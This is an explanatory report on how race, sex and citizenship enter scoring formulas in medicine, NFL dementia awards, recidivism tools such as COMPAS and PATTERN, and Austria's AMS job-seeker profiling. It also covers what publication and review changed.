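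The new race-neutral average for lung function does not fit everyone equally well. *Impact of race-neutral global reference equations on spirometry interpretation in healthy children* (2024) found that several of the old race-specific equations fitted healthy Gambian children better than the new one did. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) cites studies in which Black people's lung function was 12 to 15% lower than white people's after accounting for age, sex and height.

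Supporters of the change accept that average lung function differs by race, but deny that the difference is harmless. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) summarises evidence that low lung function has similar implications for survival whatever the patient's race. If so, calling a Black patient's low reading normal hides a risk. Most of the field seems to accept this argument. In a small American survey, *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (2026), 64% of respondents preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones.

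Past payments are harder to correct than the formulas. Mass General Brigham reports that the next update of the guides used to rate impairment will drop race-based lung assessments. The researchers who proposed the change also want a remedy for people whose disability or workers' compensation payments may have been too low. Kidney patients received a remedy through a mandatory national policy.

### Birth after a caesarean

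A woman who has had a caesarean can usually schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth, which may end in an unplanned caesarean if labour fails. In 2007 a federally supported research network published a calculator that estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth, and doctors across the United States adopted it. The calculator used the woman's age, body mass index and birth history, the reason for her earlier caesarean, and whether she was Black or Hispanic.

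The formula adds and subtracts amounts on a log-odds scale, then converts the total into a percentage. According to Vyas and colleagues, it subtracted 0.671 for Black women and 0.680 for Hispanic women, and added 0.888 for a previous vaginal birth. If a woman's other details gave her an estimated 71% chance of success, the subtraction for Black women lowered the estimate to 56%.

That drop could change the advice she got. *Automating Racism* describes research in which, among patients who scored below 60%, those who attempted a vaginal birth had twice the complications of those who scheduled a caesarean. This gave doctors a reason to recommend surgery to patients with such scores. The woman in the example would score below 60% only because of her race.

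Vyas and colleagues point out that marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success in the developers' data, but the developers left those out and kept race.

The network removed race and ethnicity in 2021. William Grobman and colleagues, who had built the original, refitted it with a new input, whether the woman takes medication for chronic high blood pressure. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. High blood pressure is more common among Black women in the United States than among white women, so the replacement is also correlated with race, but a Black woman without the condition no longer loses points. Some of the new input's weight may still come from its correlation with race. Fitting the model to the same data with and without race, and comparing the two weights for blood pressure medication, would show how much.

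*Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode Among Individuals* (2025) gives some idea of the harm that steering women towards surgery may have done. Black and Latina women had more severe complications after a planned caesarean than after a successful vaginal birth, while white women's rates were similar for both. This comparison favours vaginal birth because it leaves out failed attempts, and a woman can't know beforehand whether hers will succeed. Black women whose attempts ended in an unplanned caesarean had the highest estimated risk of all.

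### Urine tests for feverish children

About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary tract infection. Doctors need a urine sample to find out, and at that age getting one quickly means inserting a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc, a calculator published in 2018, estimates a child's risk of infection from a few facts and originally recommended taking a sample if the risk was 2% or higher. One of those facts was whether the child was Black, and the estimated risk was about 2.5 times as high for otherwise similar children who were not.

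The developers reexamined the race term in 2020. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing it narrowed the racial gap in how many infections the calculator caught, with almost no effect on the total. The developers still kept the formula and added an alert for any child whose race had changed the result. In 2022 they removed race and added two inputs, a past urinary infection and a fever lasting at least 48 hours.

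Both new inputs have an obvious medical connection to infection. A recorded past infection could still reproduce some of the old race adjustment, because doctors who test Black children less often will find fewer of their infections. A 2011 American guideline also classed Black children as low risk. The effect is probably small, since few children this young have a recorded past infection.

The new version of the calculator performs well overall. Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, 111 of whom had an infection. At the 2% threshold, the calculator would have caught 96.4% of the infections, missing four, and would have tested 1,719 children. The hospitals' own doctors did slightly better, missing two infections and testing 1,157 children.

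Anderson and colleagues asked whether removing race from the calculator had made children better off. They modelled the decisions from catheter to antibiotics and valued each possible outcome based on its cost. The calculator without race caught infections at significantly more similar rates in Black children and other children. The expected value of the outcomes barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499, where higher is better. The difference in outcomes between the groups shrank, but by an amount that chance could easily explain.

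Many individual recommendations did change, however, as the table shows.

| Children | Catheter newly recommended | Catheter no longer recommended | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27 | 7 | 78 |
| Not Black | 8 | 35 | 137 |

The total number of catheters stayed about the same, so the revision mostly shifted the discomfort and risk of infection from one group to the other. A hospital that tracked only its overall catheter rate would have missed this shift. The averages depend on the researchers' simplifying assumptions, including using dollar costs to measure how well a child fares.

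### Dementia awards for football players

In 2013 the National Football League (NFL) agreed to pay retired players for brain injuries linked to concussions, in a settlement worth about $1 billion. To qualify for a dementia award, a player had to score well below his expected level on tests of memory and thinking. The expected level came from norms, which are average scores for healthy people of the same age, education, sex and race.

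The norms for Black people were lower. Suppose the norm is 50 points for a white man and 45 for a Black man with the same education, and a player qualifies if he scores at least 8 points below his norm. If both men score 40, only the white man qualifies.

Neurologists developed the two-track system in the 1990s as a crude way to allow for social and economic background, according to WHYY's *NFL agrees to end race-based brain testing in $1B settlement* (2021). In a clinic, a lower norm can protect a patient with poor schooling from a false diagnosis of dementia, but in the settlement it blocked payments. Unlike the laboratories that had used the kidney equation, the league saved money by keeping race in the calculation, and it appealed some awards to Black players because their doctors had not applied the race adjustment.

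Doctors who gave the tests knew about the norms. WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports that the public did not notice the adjustment for several years, until lawyers for two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The lawyers suspected that white men were winning awards at two or three times the rate of Black men, but the fund had published no figures by race to confirm it.

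An ABC News investigation in early 2021 uncovered emails and data suggesting that the rules made it harder for Black players to qualify. The judge dismissed the lawsuit on procedural grounds but ordered the league and the players' lawyers into mediation. Both the league and the lawyer representing all the players had defended the practice before yielding to public pressure. Their agreement, described in ABC News' *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program*, banned race norms and any appeal arguing that they should have been used. The league admitted no wrongdoing.

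The agreement required a panel of experts to produce new "race neutral" norms. That label does not specify which facts about a player determine his expected score, and some of those facts could bring race back indirectly. Katherine Possin, a neuropsychologist, proposed replacing race with language, literacy, occupation and financial status, according to UCSF's *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* (2020). All four are correlated with race in the United States, but they would measure the background that race crudely stood in for, so a Black player with a university degree and a well-paid job would no longer get the lower norm. A poor player of any race might still have to show a steeper decline than a richer one to be paid.

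Of the first 646 Black players whose tests the administrators rescored, nearly half qualified for benefits. Sixty-one had early to moderate dementia, with average awards above $600,000. Nearly 250 had milder dementia and could get up to $35,000 in further testing and treatment. These men had the strongest claims, so the success rate among the thousands of others is likely to be lower. The Los Angeles Times (2022) described a Black player who died at 57 and whose claim would fail even under the new scoring, because his diagnoses did not fit the settlement's categories.

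Players then challenged the same practice in the league's separate disability and retirement plans. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026) reports a proposed settlement under which the plans would rescore non-white players' tests going back to 2012. The plans deny wrongdoing and say they told their doctors in June 2021 to stop adjusting for race.

### A score with no race term

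In 2019, a year before the Vyas list, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial programme that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The programme would not have been on the list because race was not among its inputs. At one large hospital, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the programme gave the same score.

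The programme estimated each patient's future health costs and treated high cost as a sign of high need. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the programme gave Black patients lower scores. The problem lay in the quantity the model had learned to predict, not in an input that stood in for race.

The researchers found this because they had the scores, medical records and costs of nearly 50,000 patients, and could compare the scores with actual illness. Neither a list of inputs nor a paired test would have revealed it. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

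Vyas and colleagues could read the formulas and warn of possible harm, while Obermeyer and colleagues found harm first and traced it back to the formula. Few researchers can get the data needed to do that, so similar faults in other commercial scores are harder to find than a race term in a formula printed in a journal.

### Should some predictions keep race?

Some researchers think medicine is removing race too readily. In a 2023 paper in PNAS, Charles Manski, John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani argued that a doctor who wants the best result for each patient does at least as well with more information, because the doctor can ignore whatever doesn't help. If disease risk differs by race among patients who otherwise look alike, a formula without race will lead doctors to overtreat some of them and undertreat others. In their model, patients of every race benefit when doctors take race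 into account. The infection calculator illustrates their concern, because more Black children now face a catheter even though their average risk in the original data was lower.

Another argument for including race is that it can compensate for poor data. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 American adults. Family history is a standard warning sign, but it predicted cancer less well for Black participants, probably because doctors document it less reliably for them. A model without race therefore underestimated their risk. Adding race corrected this and put more Black people in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. The finding is compatible with Obermeyer's other study, in which a model without race also underestimated Black patients' needs.

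Vyas and colleagues accept that race predicts many outcomes, but they don't think this is enough to justify putting it in a formula. They would ask whether the evidence is robust, whether a plausible cause explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce or worsen inequality. The question about causes matters most. If Black women's attempts at vaginal birth failed more often partly because hospitals treated them worse, the old childbirth calculator could predict failure accurately and still be a bad reason to recommend surgery. Manski and colleagues show that accurate information helps a doctor choose among the existing options, but their argument does less to address the worry that doctors will mistake the effects of poor care for a biological difference.

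The racial categories are also crude. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a Dominican woman who is both Black and Hispanic. Applying both deductions in the old childbirth calculator would lower her estimated chance of success from 71% to 39%, and the guidelines didn't say whether to apply both.

Anderson and colleagues build on work by Coots and colleagues, who judged models with and without race by the decisions and outcomes they produce as well as by their accuracy. When adding or removing race changes a patient's recommendation, the patient's risk is usually close to the cut-off, where testing and not testing are about equally good. This would help explain why average outcomes barely changed with the infection calculator. Removing race did little measurable good there, and keeping it would have done little good either. The argument is weaker for decisions where a small change in a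 score determines whether someone receives $600,000 or a kidney.

*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) supports what it calls a race-aware approach, which can mean using knowledge of racial inequality to choose better rules that don't use a patient's race. Black patients often spent longer on dialysis than white patients before joining the transplant list. In 2014 the national transplant system began counting everyone's waiting time from their first regular dialysis if that came before listing. Afterwards, the gap between the rates at which Black and white patients joined the list narrowed, although the rates fell for all groups.

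## What publication changed in recidivism scores

A recidivism score estimates how likely it is that police will arrest a person again. American judges see these scores when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial or what sentence to pass, and federal prisons use one to decide who can earn early release faster. Almost all the medical formulas were public, so it is hard to tell how much publication helped to correct them. Courts and prisons use both published and secret scores, which allows a rough comparison.

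### From a record to a risk band

The federal prison tool is PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Its developers fitted a statistical model to the records of people who had left federal prison, to find which facts predicted a new arrest or a return to custody within three years. They turned the model's coefficients into points. For example, the men's coefficient for age was 0.07 per age band, so each younger band adds 7 points, rising over six bands from 0 for men over 60 to 35 for men under 26. In the separate table for women, each younger band adds 6.

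The points below come from the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. They apply to a man and a woman with identical records and no history of violence or escape.

| Fact | Man's points | Woman's points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 21 | 18 |
| 7 to 9 criminal history points (a federal measure of past convictions) | 24 | 24 |
| High-school diploma | −2 | −6 |
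| Untreated drug problem | 0 | 0 |
| One minor breach of prison rules, over a year ago | 1 | 1 |
| Two prison courses completed | −6 | −4 |
| One work programme completed | −1 | −2 |
| **Total** | **37** | **31** |

The total places each prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high band. The low band now runs from 6 to 39 for men and from 8 to 38 for women, so both of these prisoners are in it. A separate scale covers violent offences, and the prison service uses whichever band is higher. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), prisoners with eligible offences earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes, or 15 days if they stay in the minimum or low band.

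### What outsiders can see

The two best-known scores in American courts work similarly but differ in how much of their method is public. COMPAS, owned by Northpointe (now equivant), rates defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that the scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment, but would not share the calculations.

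The Public Safety Assessment, which judges use before trial, is much more open. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the developers started with 960 possible risk factors and the records of 746,525 released defendants. They ended with nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives each factor's weight and explains how the points become a score from 1 to 6. Missing a court date in the past two years raises the estimated risks of both missing another and being arrested again, while an older missed date affects only the risk of missing another.

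| | COMPAS | Public Safety Assessment | PATTERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs public | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Weights public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race an input | No | No | No |
| Sex an input | Yes, but how is disputed | No | Yes, through separate tables |
| Regular public review required by law | No | No | Yes, every year |

A COMPAS report can list a defendant's answers to many of the questions, but not how much each answer counts. Critics sometimes overstate how secret the tool is. *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, the American association of pretrial agencies, recommends transparent tools and quotes researchers who say that the company behind COMPAS refuses to share even the factors.

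### Broward County

ProPublica tested COMPAS without access to its weights. Its reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "flagged" means a medium or high score.

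| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders flagged) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders not flagged) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (share of flagged people who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

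Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, because a judge needs a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant. The predictive value was roughly the same for both groups. ProPublica answered that this test reflects the view of the judges who use the score, and that defendants who are wrongly flagged see it very differently.

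*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how the reporters built their dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Others could find the mistake because the reporters had put their data and calculations online.

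### Why both tests cannot be met

Northpointe and ProPublica both described the same scores correctly. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

In group A the score therefore flags 30 reoffenders and 20 others. In group B it flags 12 reoffenders and 8 others. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, but the false positive rate is 40% in group A (20 out of 50) and 10% in group B (8 out of 80). To raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, the score would have to flag 32 people who don't reoffend. If it still flagged 12 reoffenders, a flag in group B would then be right only 27% of the time.

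Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − predictive value)/predictive value × (1 − false negative rate)

The first term is the odds of reoffending, which are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. If the predictive value and false negative rate are the same for both groups, the other terms are equal too, so group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

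Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions. In each group, 30% of the people scored at 30% risk should reoffend, and the same should hold for other scores. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those two cases. The result applies to any method of scoring, including a judge's own estimates.

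The proofs explain the gap in error rates, but the gap can still do harm. Chouldechova works out the effect of a flag that lengthens a sentence. If it adds 12 months, the average Black defendant in Broward who would not have reoffended serves about 2.6 months more than the average white defendant who would not have. That is 12 times the difference between the two groups' false positive rates, which round to 45% and 23%. The proofs also take the reoffending rates as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% reoffending rate for Black defendants partly reflects policing, and equal predictive value is less reassuring.

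Publishing COMPAS's weights would not have settled this argument, which was about outcomes and what counts as fair. The weights mattered more in a dispute over the model's use of sex, which reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court that summer.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned it when ruling out probation. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the score violated his right to due process because its formula was secret, it described groups instead of him, and it took sex into account. FindLaw publishes the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion of 13 July 2016 as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

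On secrecy, the court pointed out that the report listed 21 questions with Loomis's answers, such as his 12 previous arrests, so he could check those facts and argue that the score was wrong. He had also seen everything the judge saw.

Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it asked men and women the same questions and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. These methods can have opposite effects. If being male adds points, a man scores higher than an otherwise identical woman. If the company ranks people within their sex, and women's raw scores tend to be lower, a man gets a lower rank than he would in a mixed group. Anyone with the formula could have settled the question with a paired test.

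The court allowed the use of sex under either account. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignores this will misclassify both sexes, so including sex improves accuracy, which also benefits defendants. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down different beer-buying ages for men and women despite the statistics offered to justify them. But that case rested on the right to equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked. He also had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

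The accuracy argument is plausible for a formula that uses sex to make predictions, but weaker for one that only ranks people against others of their sex, and the court did not know which kind COMPAS used. No one had yet tested COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. One concurring justice wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

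The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
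- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking;
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood because the judge said it would have been the same without the score. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an announcement by COMPAS's maker, equivant, presented the ruling as an endorsement of COMPAS in sentencing. The warnings tell judges that the weights are secret but give them no way to find out what they are.

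### Leaving sex out

The Broward data offer some support for the court's view that a score needs to account for sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of the men. Women were also 19% more likely to get a medium or high score than men of similar age, record and later conduct. A judge who reads "high risk" the same way for both sexes will overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

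Because the formula is secret, these figures can't show why the women's scores were too high. A formula that ignores sex would produce this pattern, and so would one that ranks women only against other women.

PATTERN has separate tables for men and women. Among people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year, 31.4% of women and 46.8% of men reoffended within three years, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The gaps were much smaller between men and women in the same risk band.

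| PATTERN band | Men who reoffended | Women who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% |

A band therefore indicates nearly the same risk for both sexes, except at the top, where it still overstates women's risk. The women in the two datasets differ, so the contrast with COMPAS is only suggestive.

The Public Safety Assessment does not use sex, and *The Public Safety Assessment*, a description for California's courts, calls it race- and gender-neutral, which is true of its inputs. But a man and a woman with the same nine answers get the same score, so if women with those answers reoffend less often than men with the same answers, the score overstates the women's risk.

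### PATTERN's corrections

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create the tool, review it every year and publish the results. The department hired developers in April 2019, published the first version in July, then invited public comment and held listening sessions. In response, the revised version of January 2020 dropped age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence, two inputs that people believed made racial disparities worse. It also gave more credit for recent good behaviour.

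Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, carried out the first yearly review. They obtained the developers' data and code and found a series of mistakes, which they reported in January 2021. The code had counted starting a course as finishing it, and each day of work in the prison factories as a separate completed work programme. Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. Under the corrected weights, about 4% of the men and women then in prison crossed the line that determines how much credit they can earn.

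The scoring instructions also contained errors. The violence scale for women, for instance, gave twice the intended points for criminal history. The prison service corrected the instructions and reassessed 1,745 people whose risk band had been wrong.

Staff also misapplied the formula, and nobody could have found these errors by reading the published points table. They had been filling in the forms by hand, and when analysts ran the same records through a computer program, more than 20% of prisoners came out in a different band. The prison service automated the scoring in August 2021.

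The department published the rebuilt version in December 2021 and adopted it in April 2022, after the attorney general had moved the boundaries between the risk bands to reduce racial disparities. The upper limit of the men's low-risk band rose from 32 points to 39. The man in the worked example, who scored 37, would have been medium risk under the December boundaries but is low risk under the April ones, so he can earn five more days of credit a month.

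Moving the boundaries changed how many people of each race fell into each band, but not how well the points predicted reoffending. On the general scale, Black men were less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. The reviewers estimated the difference at 2% for men released in the 2016 fiscal year, 3% for 2017 and over 6% for 2019. The general scale underestimated the risk of Native American men by about 12%. For Black men, the violence scale underestimated risk by about 5%.

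The error rates for 2019 resemble those in Broward. PATTERN put 41% of Black men who did not reoffend in the medium or high band, but 19% of white men who did not. Its predictive value was also lower for Black men, at 66% compared with 72% for white men, so it failed both the test ProPublica had applied to COMPAS and the one Northpointe had preferred.

The National Institute of Justice calls the unequal prediction its main concern about PATTERN. One option is to predict new convictions instead of arrests, which might remove some of the effect of uneven policing. In September 2023 the prison service announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect conviction data, but the institute could not say when the data would be ready.

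That review, the fourth, came out in August 2024. Hester and Labrecque also published *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* in an academic journal (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025). In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to run its First Step Act programmes, including the calculation of time credits. The announcement does not mention PATTERN or its racial disparities.

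### Whether publication made the difference

Of the three tools, PATTERN is the most open and has the longest public record of corrections. The Public Safety Assessment complicates the comparison because its formula has been public since at least 2016 but has no comparable history of repairs. Its current official description, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, still lists nine factors. Researchers have published validation studies of the tool. It may have needed fewer repairs, or its owners may have had less reason to make them.

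The yearly review required by Congress probably mattered more than the published weights. The most serious mistakes in PATTERN were in the developers' data and code, which the department paid reviewers to examine, and those mistakes were not visible in the points table. Publication helped most clearly during the public comments of 2019, because people needed to know the inputs before they could object to particular ones.

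PATTERN may also have needed more correction than the others. Its developers published the first version about three months after signing the contract, and a tool built that quickly is likely to contain more errors than one that has been used for years. PATTERN's owner also had no product to protect, whereas Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret.

Corrections to a secret formula are hard to see. If the company changed the weights in COMPAS after 2016, outsiders could find out only from the company or by collecting a new set of scores and outcomes, as ProPublica did. PATTERN's record of errors is long partly because the law requires the government to publish it.

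## What happened when European agencies' scoring became public

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced that a computer score would help decide how much support each unemployed person received. When critics asked for a paper on its method, the agency released one with a formula that lowered the score for being a woman, for a woman's care duties and for citizenship of a country outside the European Union. The data protection authority banned the system before it was fully in use. The agency won its court case five years later, after it had deleted everything. Dutch and French agencies used scores with no input for origin or nationality, and exposure had different results there.

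### The Austrian formula

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), a paper from the contractor that built the system, describes two forecasts for each job seeker. The short-term forecast is the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term forecast is the chance of at least 180 days within two years. Job seekers with a short-term chance above 66% go into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% go into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

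The published formula gives the short-term chance at the start of unemployment for people with a complete four-year record. It adds up weights and converts the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The starting point is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, who works in services, lives in a region with a strong job market and had a job for most of the past four years. His total is 0.10, which gives a 52% chance. The table changes one fact about him at a time, except that care duties count only for women.

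| Change | Weight | Chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Lives in one of the weakest regions | −0.83 | 33% |

This is direct use of sex and citizenship, though both weights are small beside those for age, health and region.

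The formula was also only an illustration of the real procedure. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* that the system sorted past job seekers into small cells of people with the same combination of characteristics. If 25 of the 50 people in a cell had found enough work, the system gave the next person with that combination a 50% chance of doing so. The real system also used sex directly, as one of the characteristics that defined the cells, but it had no single weight for sex that anyone could read off.

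The contractor ran 96 versions of the calculation, for different forecasts, lengths of unemployment and types of employment record. The agency had released only two of them, according to Kayser-Bril's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (2019).

### Why support went to the middle

The agency planned to spend least on the high group, because it expected those people to find work anyway. It planned to offer the low group fewer of its expensive programmes, which it believed did them little good, and to send them to outside counselling services instead. The middle group would keep access to almost everything. Eppel and colleagues note that this was unusual, since most countries that score job seekers use the scores to identify early the people at greatest risk of long unemployment and help them first.

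Under the Austrian rule, a lower score could bring more support or less. If the young man in the table had registered as unemployed once before in the past four years, the formula would add 0.65, giving him a 68% chance and putting him in the high group. For a woman with the same record, the deduction for being female lowers the chance to 65%, which puts her in the middle group, where the agency would offer her more support than him.

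It would work against her at the other cut-off. The paper does not give the long-term formula, but if that formula also deducted 0.14, a man with a 26% chance would be in the middle group and an otherwise identical woman, with a 23% chance, would be in the low group.

So the effect of the deduction on women as a whole depends on how many are near each cut-off. In an April 2019 letter answering questions from Austria's equal treatment ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*, AMS wrote that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two, especially the high one. One reason was that some versions of the model raised women's scores after long unemployment, because women in that position found work more often than comparable men.

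Eppel and colleagues recreated the scoring for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 and also found the largest share of women in the middle group. On average, 28% of job seekers fell into the low group, 59% into the middle and 13% into the high. Older people, people in poor health and people with few qualifications were overrepresented in the low group, as were refugees, according to the agency's letter. These people stood to lose the most, but public criticism focused on the weight for sex.

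How much they would have lost depends on whether the expensive programmes worked for them. Eppel and colleagues compared participants in four of these programmes with similar people who had not taken part, and followed them for up to five years. Wage subsidies and subsidised job projects improved employment more in the low group than in the middle one. Training courses raised employment by more percentage points in the middle group, but by a larger proportion in the low group. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, both workers' organisations, commissioned the study, but it used a standard method and directly tested the agency's central assumption.

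The study also suggests where the assumption may have come from. People in the middle group more often have a job after a programme, but they also more often find one without it. Even an accurate forecast of who will find work is therefore a poor guide to who will benefit from help.

### The outcry and the agency's defence

Journalists, researchers and privacy groups criticized the score within weeks of the paper's release. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) lists the official inquiries that followed: a question in parliament, a review by the national ombudsman board and twenty questions from the equal treatment ombud. In June 2019 the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the source code. AMS (2019) began its reply by naming the open-source programs its contractor used, such as the database PostgreSQL, but those names don't show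 how the score treats women.

Kayser-Bril asked two legal academics about the published weights. Catherine Barnard of Cambridge University thought the procedure was likely to breach the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women at work. She added that advisers' ability to overrule the score would be no defence. Miriam Kullman of the Vienna University of Economics and Business knew of no way to justify the procedure.

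The agency replied mainly that the weights described the labour market. Women and older people found work less often in the data, so an accurate forecast had to give most of them a lower chance. The agency defended the women-only weight for care duties in the same way, since its analysis had found that these duties affected job-finding among women but not among men. It rejected the complaint about citizenship, arguing that equal treatment law protects ethnic origin and that nobody can infer ethnic origin from three broad groups of countries. Allhutter and colleagues answer that the system also used separate models for people with a "migration background" and an incomplete record, and that "migration background" very probably correlates with ethnic descent.

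They also question whether such a forecast only describes people's chances of finding work. If the agency gives less help to people with low scores, fewer of them will find work, and the agency will use those results in the next update of the model. The law allowed the agency to collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used none, so any discrimination by employers appears in the score only as a lower chance of work for the people they turn away.

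Johannes Kopf, who heads the agency, also replied that it was committed to spending half its support budget on women whatever their scores. But the agency had already conceded in a letter of April 2019 that women's share might fall below half, because the minister had changed her instructions. Women's protection therefore depended on a spending target that a minister could change without changing the formula's weights.

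### Testing the score on real job seekers

Nobody outside the agency had the data behind the model, so the first test of its fairness on real people came years later and relied on a survey. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) used survey records of 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They rebuilt the agency's model for young adults from published figures and compared its forecasts with what happened to these people. The agency had ruled out the low group for anyone under 25, so the model could place them only in the high or middle group.

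The model misclassified about a third of job seekers. Most of these errors cost the agency money but did not harm the job seeker, because 85% of the people who found work had been placed in the middle group, where they would have received support they didn't need. The harmful error was to place someone in the high group who then found no work. The model did this to 7% of those who stayed out of work, and the rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men.

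Critics had objected that the 2018 formula deducts 0.14 for being female, but the measured harm to women came from the model for young adults, which adds 0.20. That model does make a large deduction, 1.05, for women with care duties, which lowers their scores and so tends to keep them in the group that gets help.

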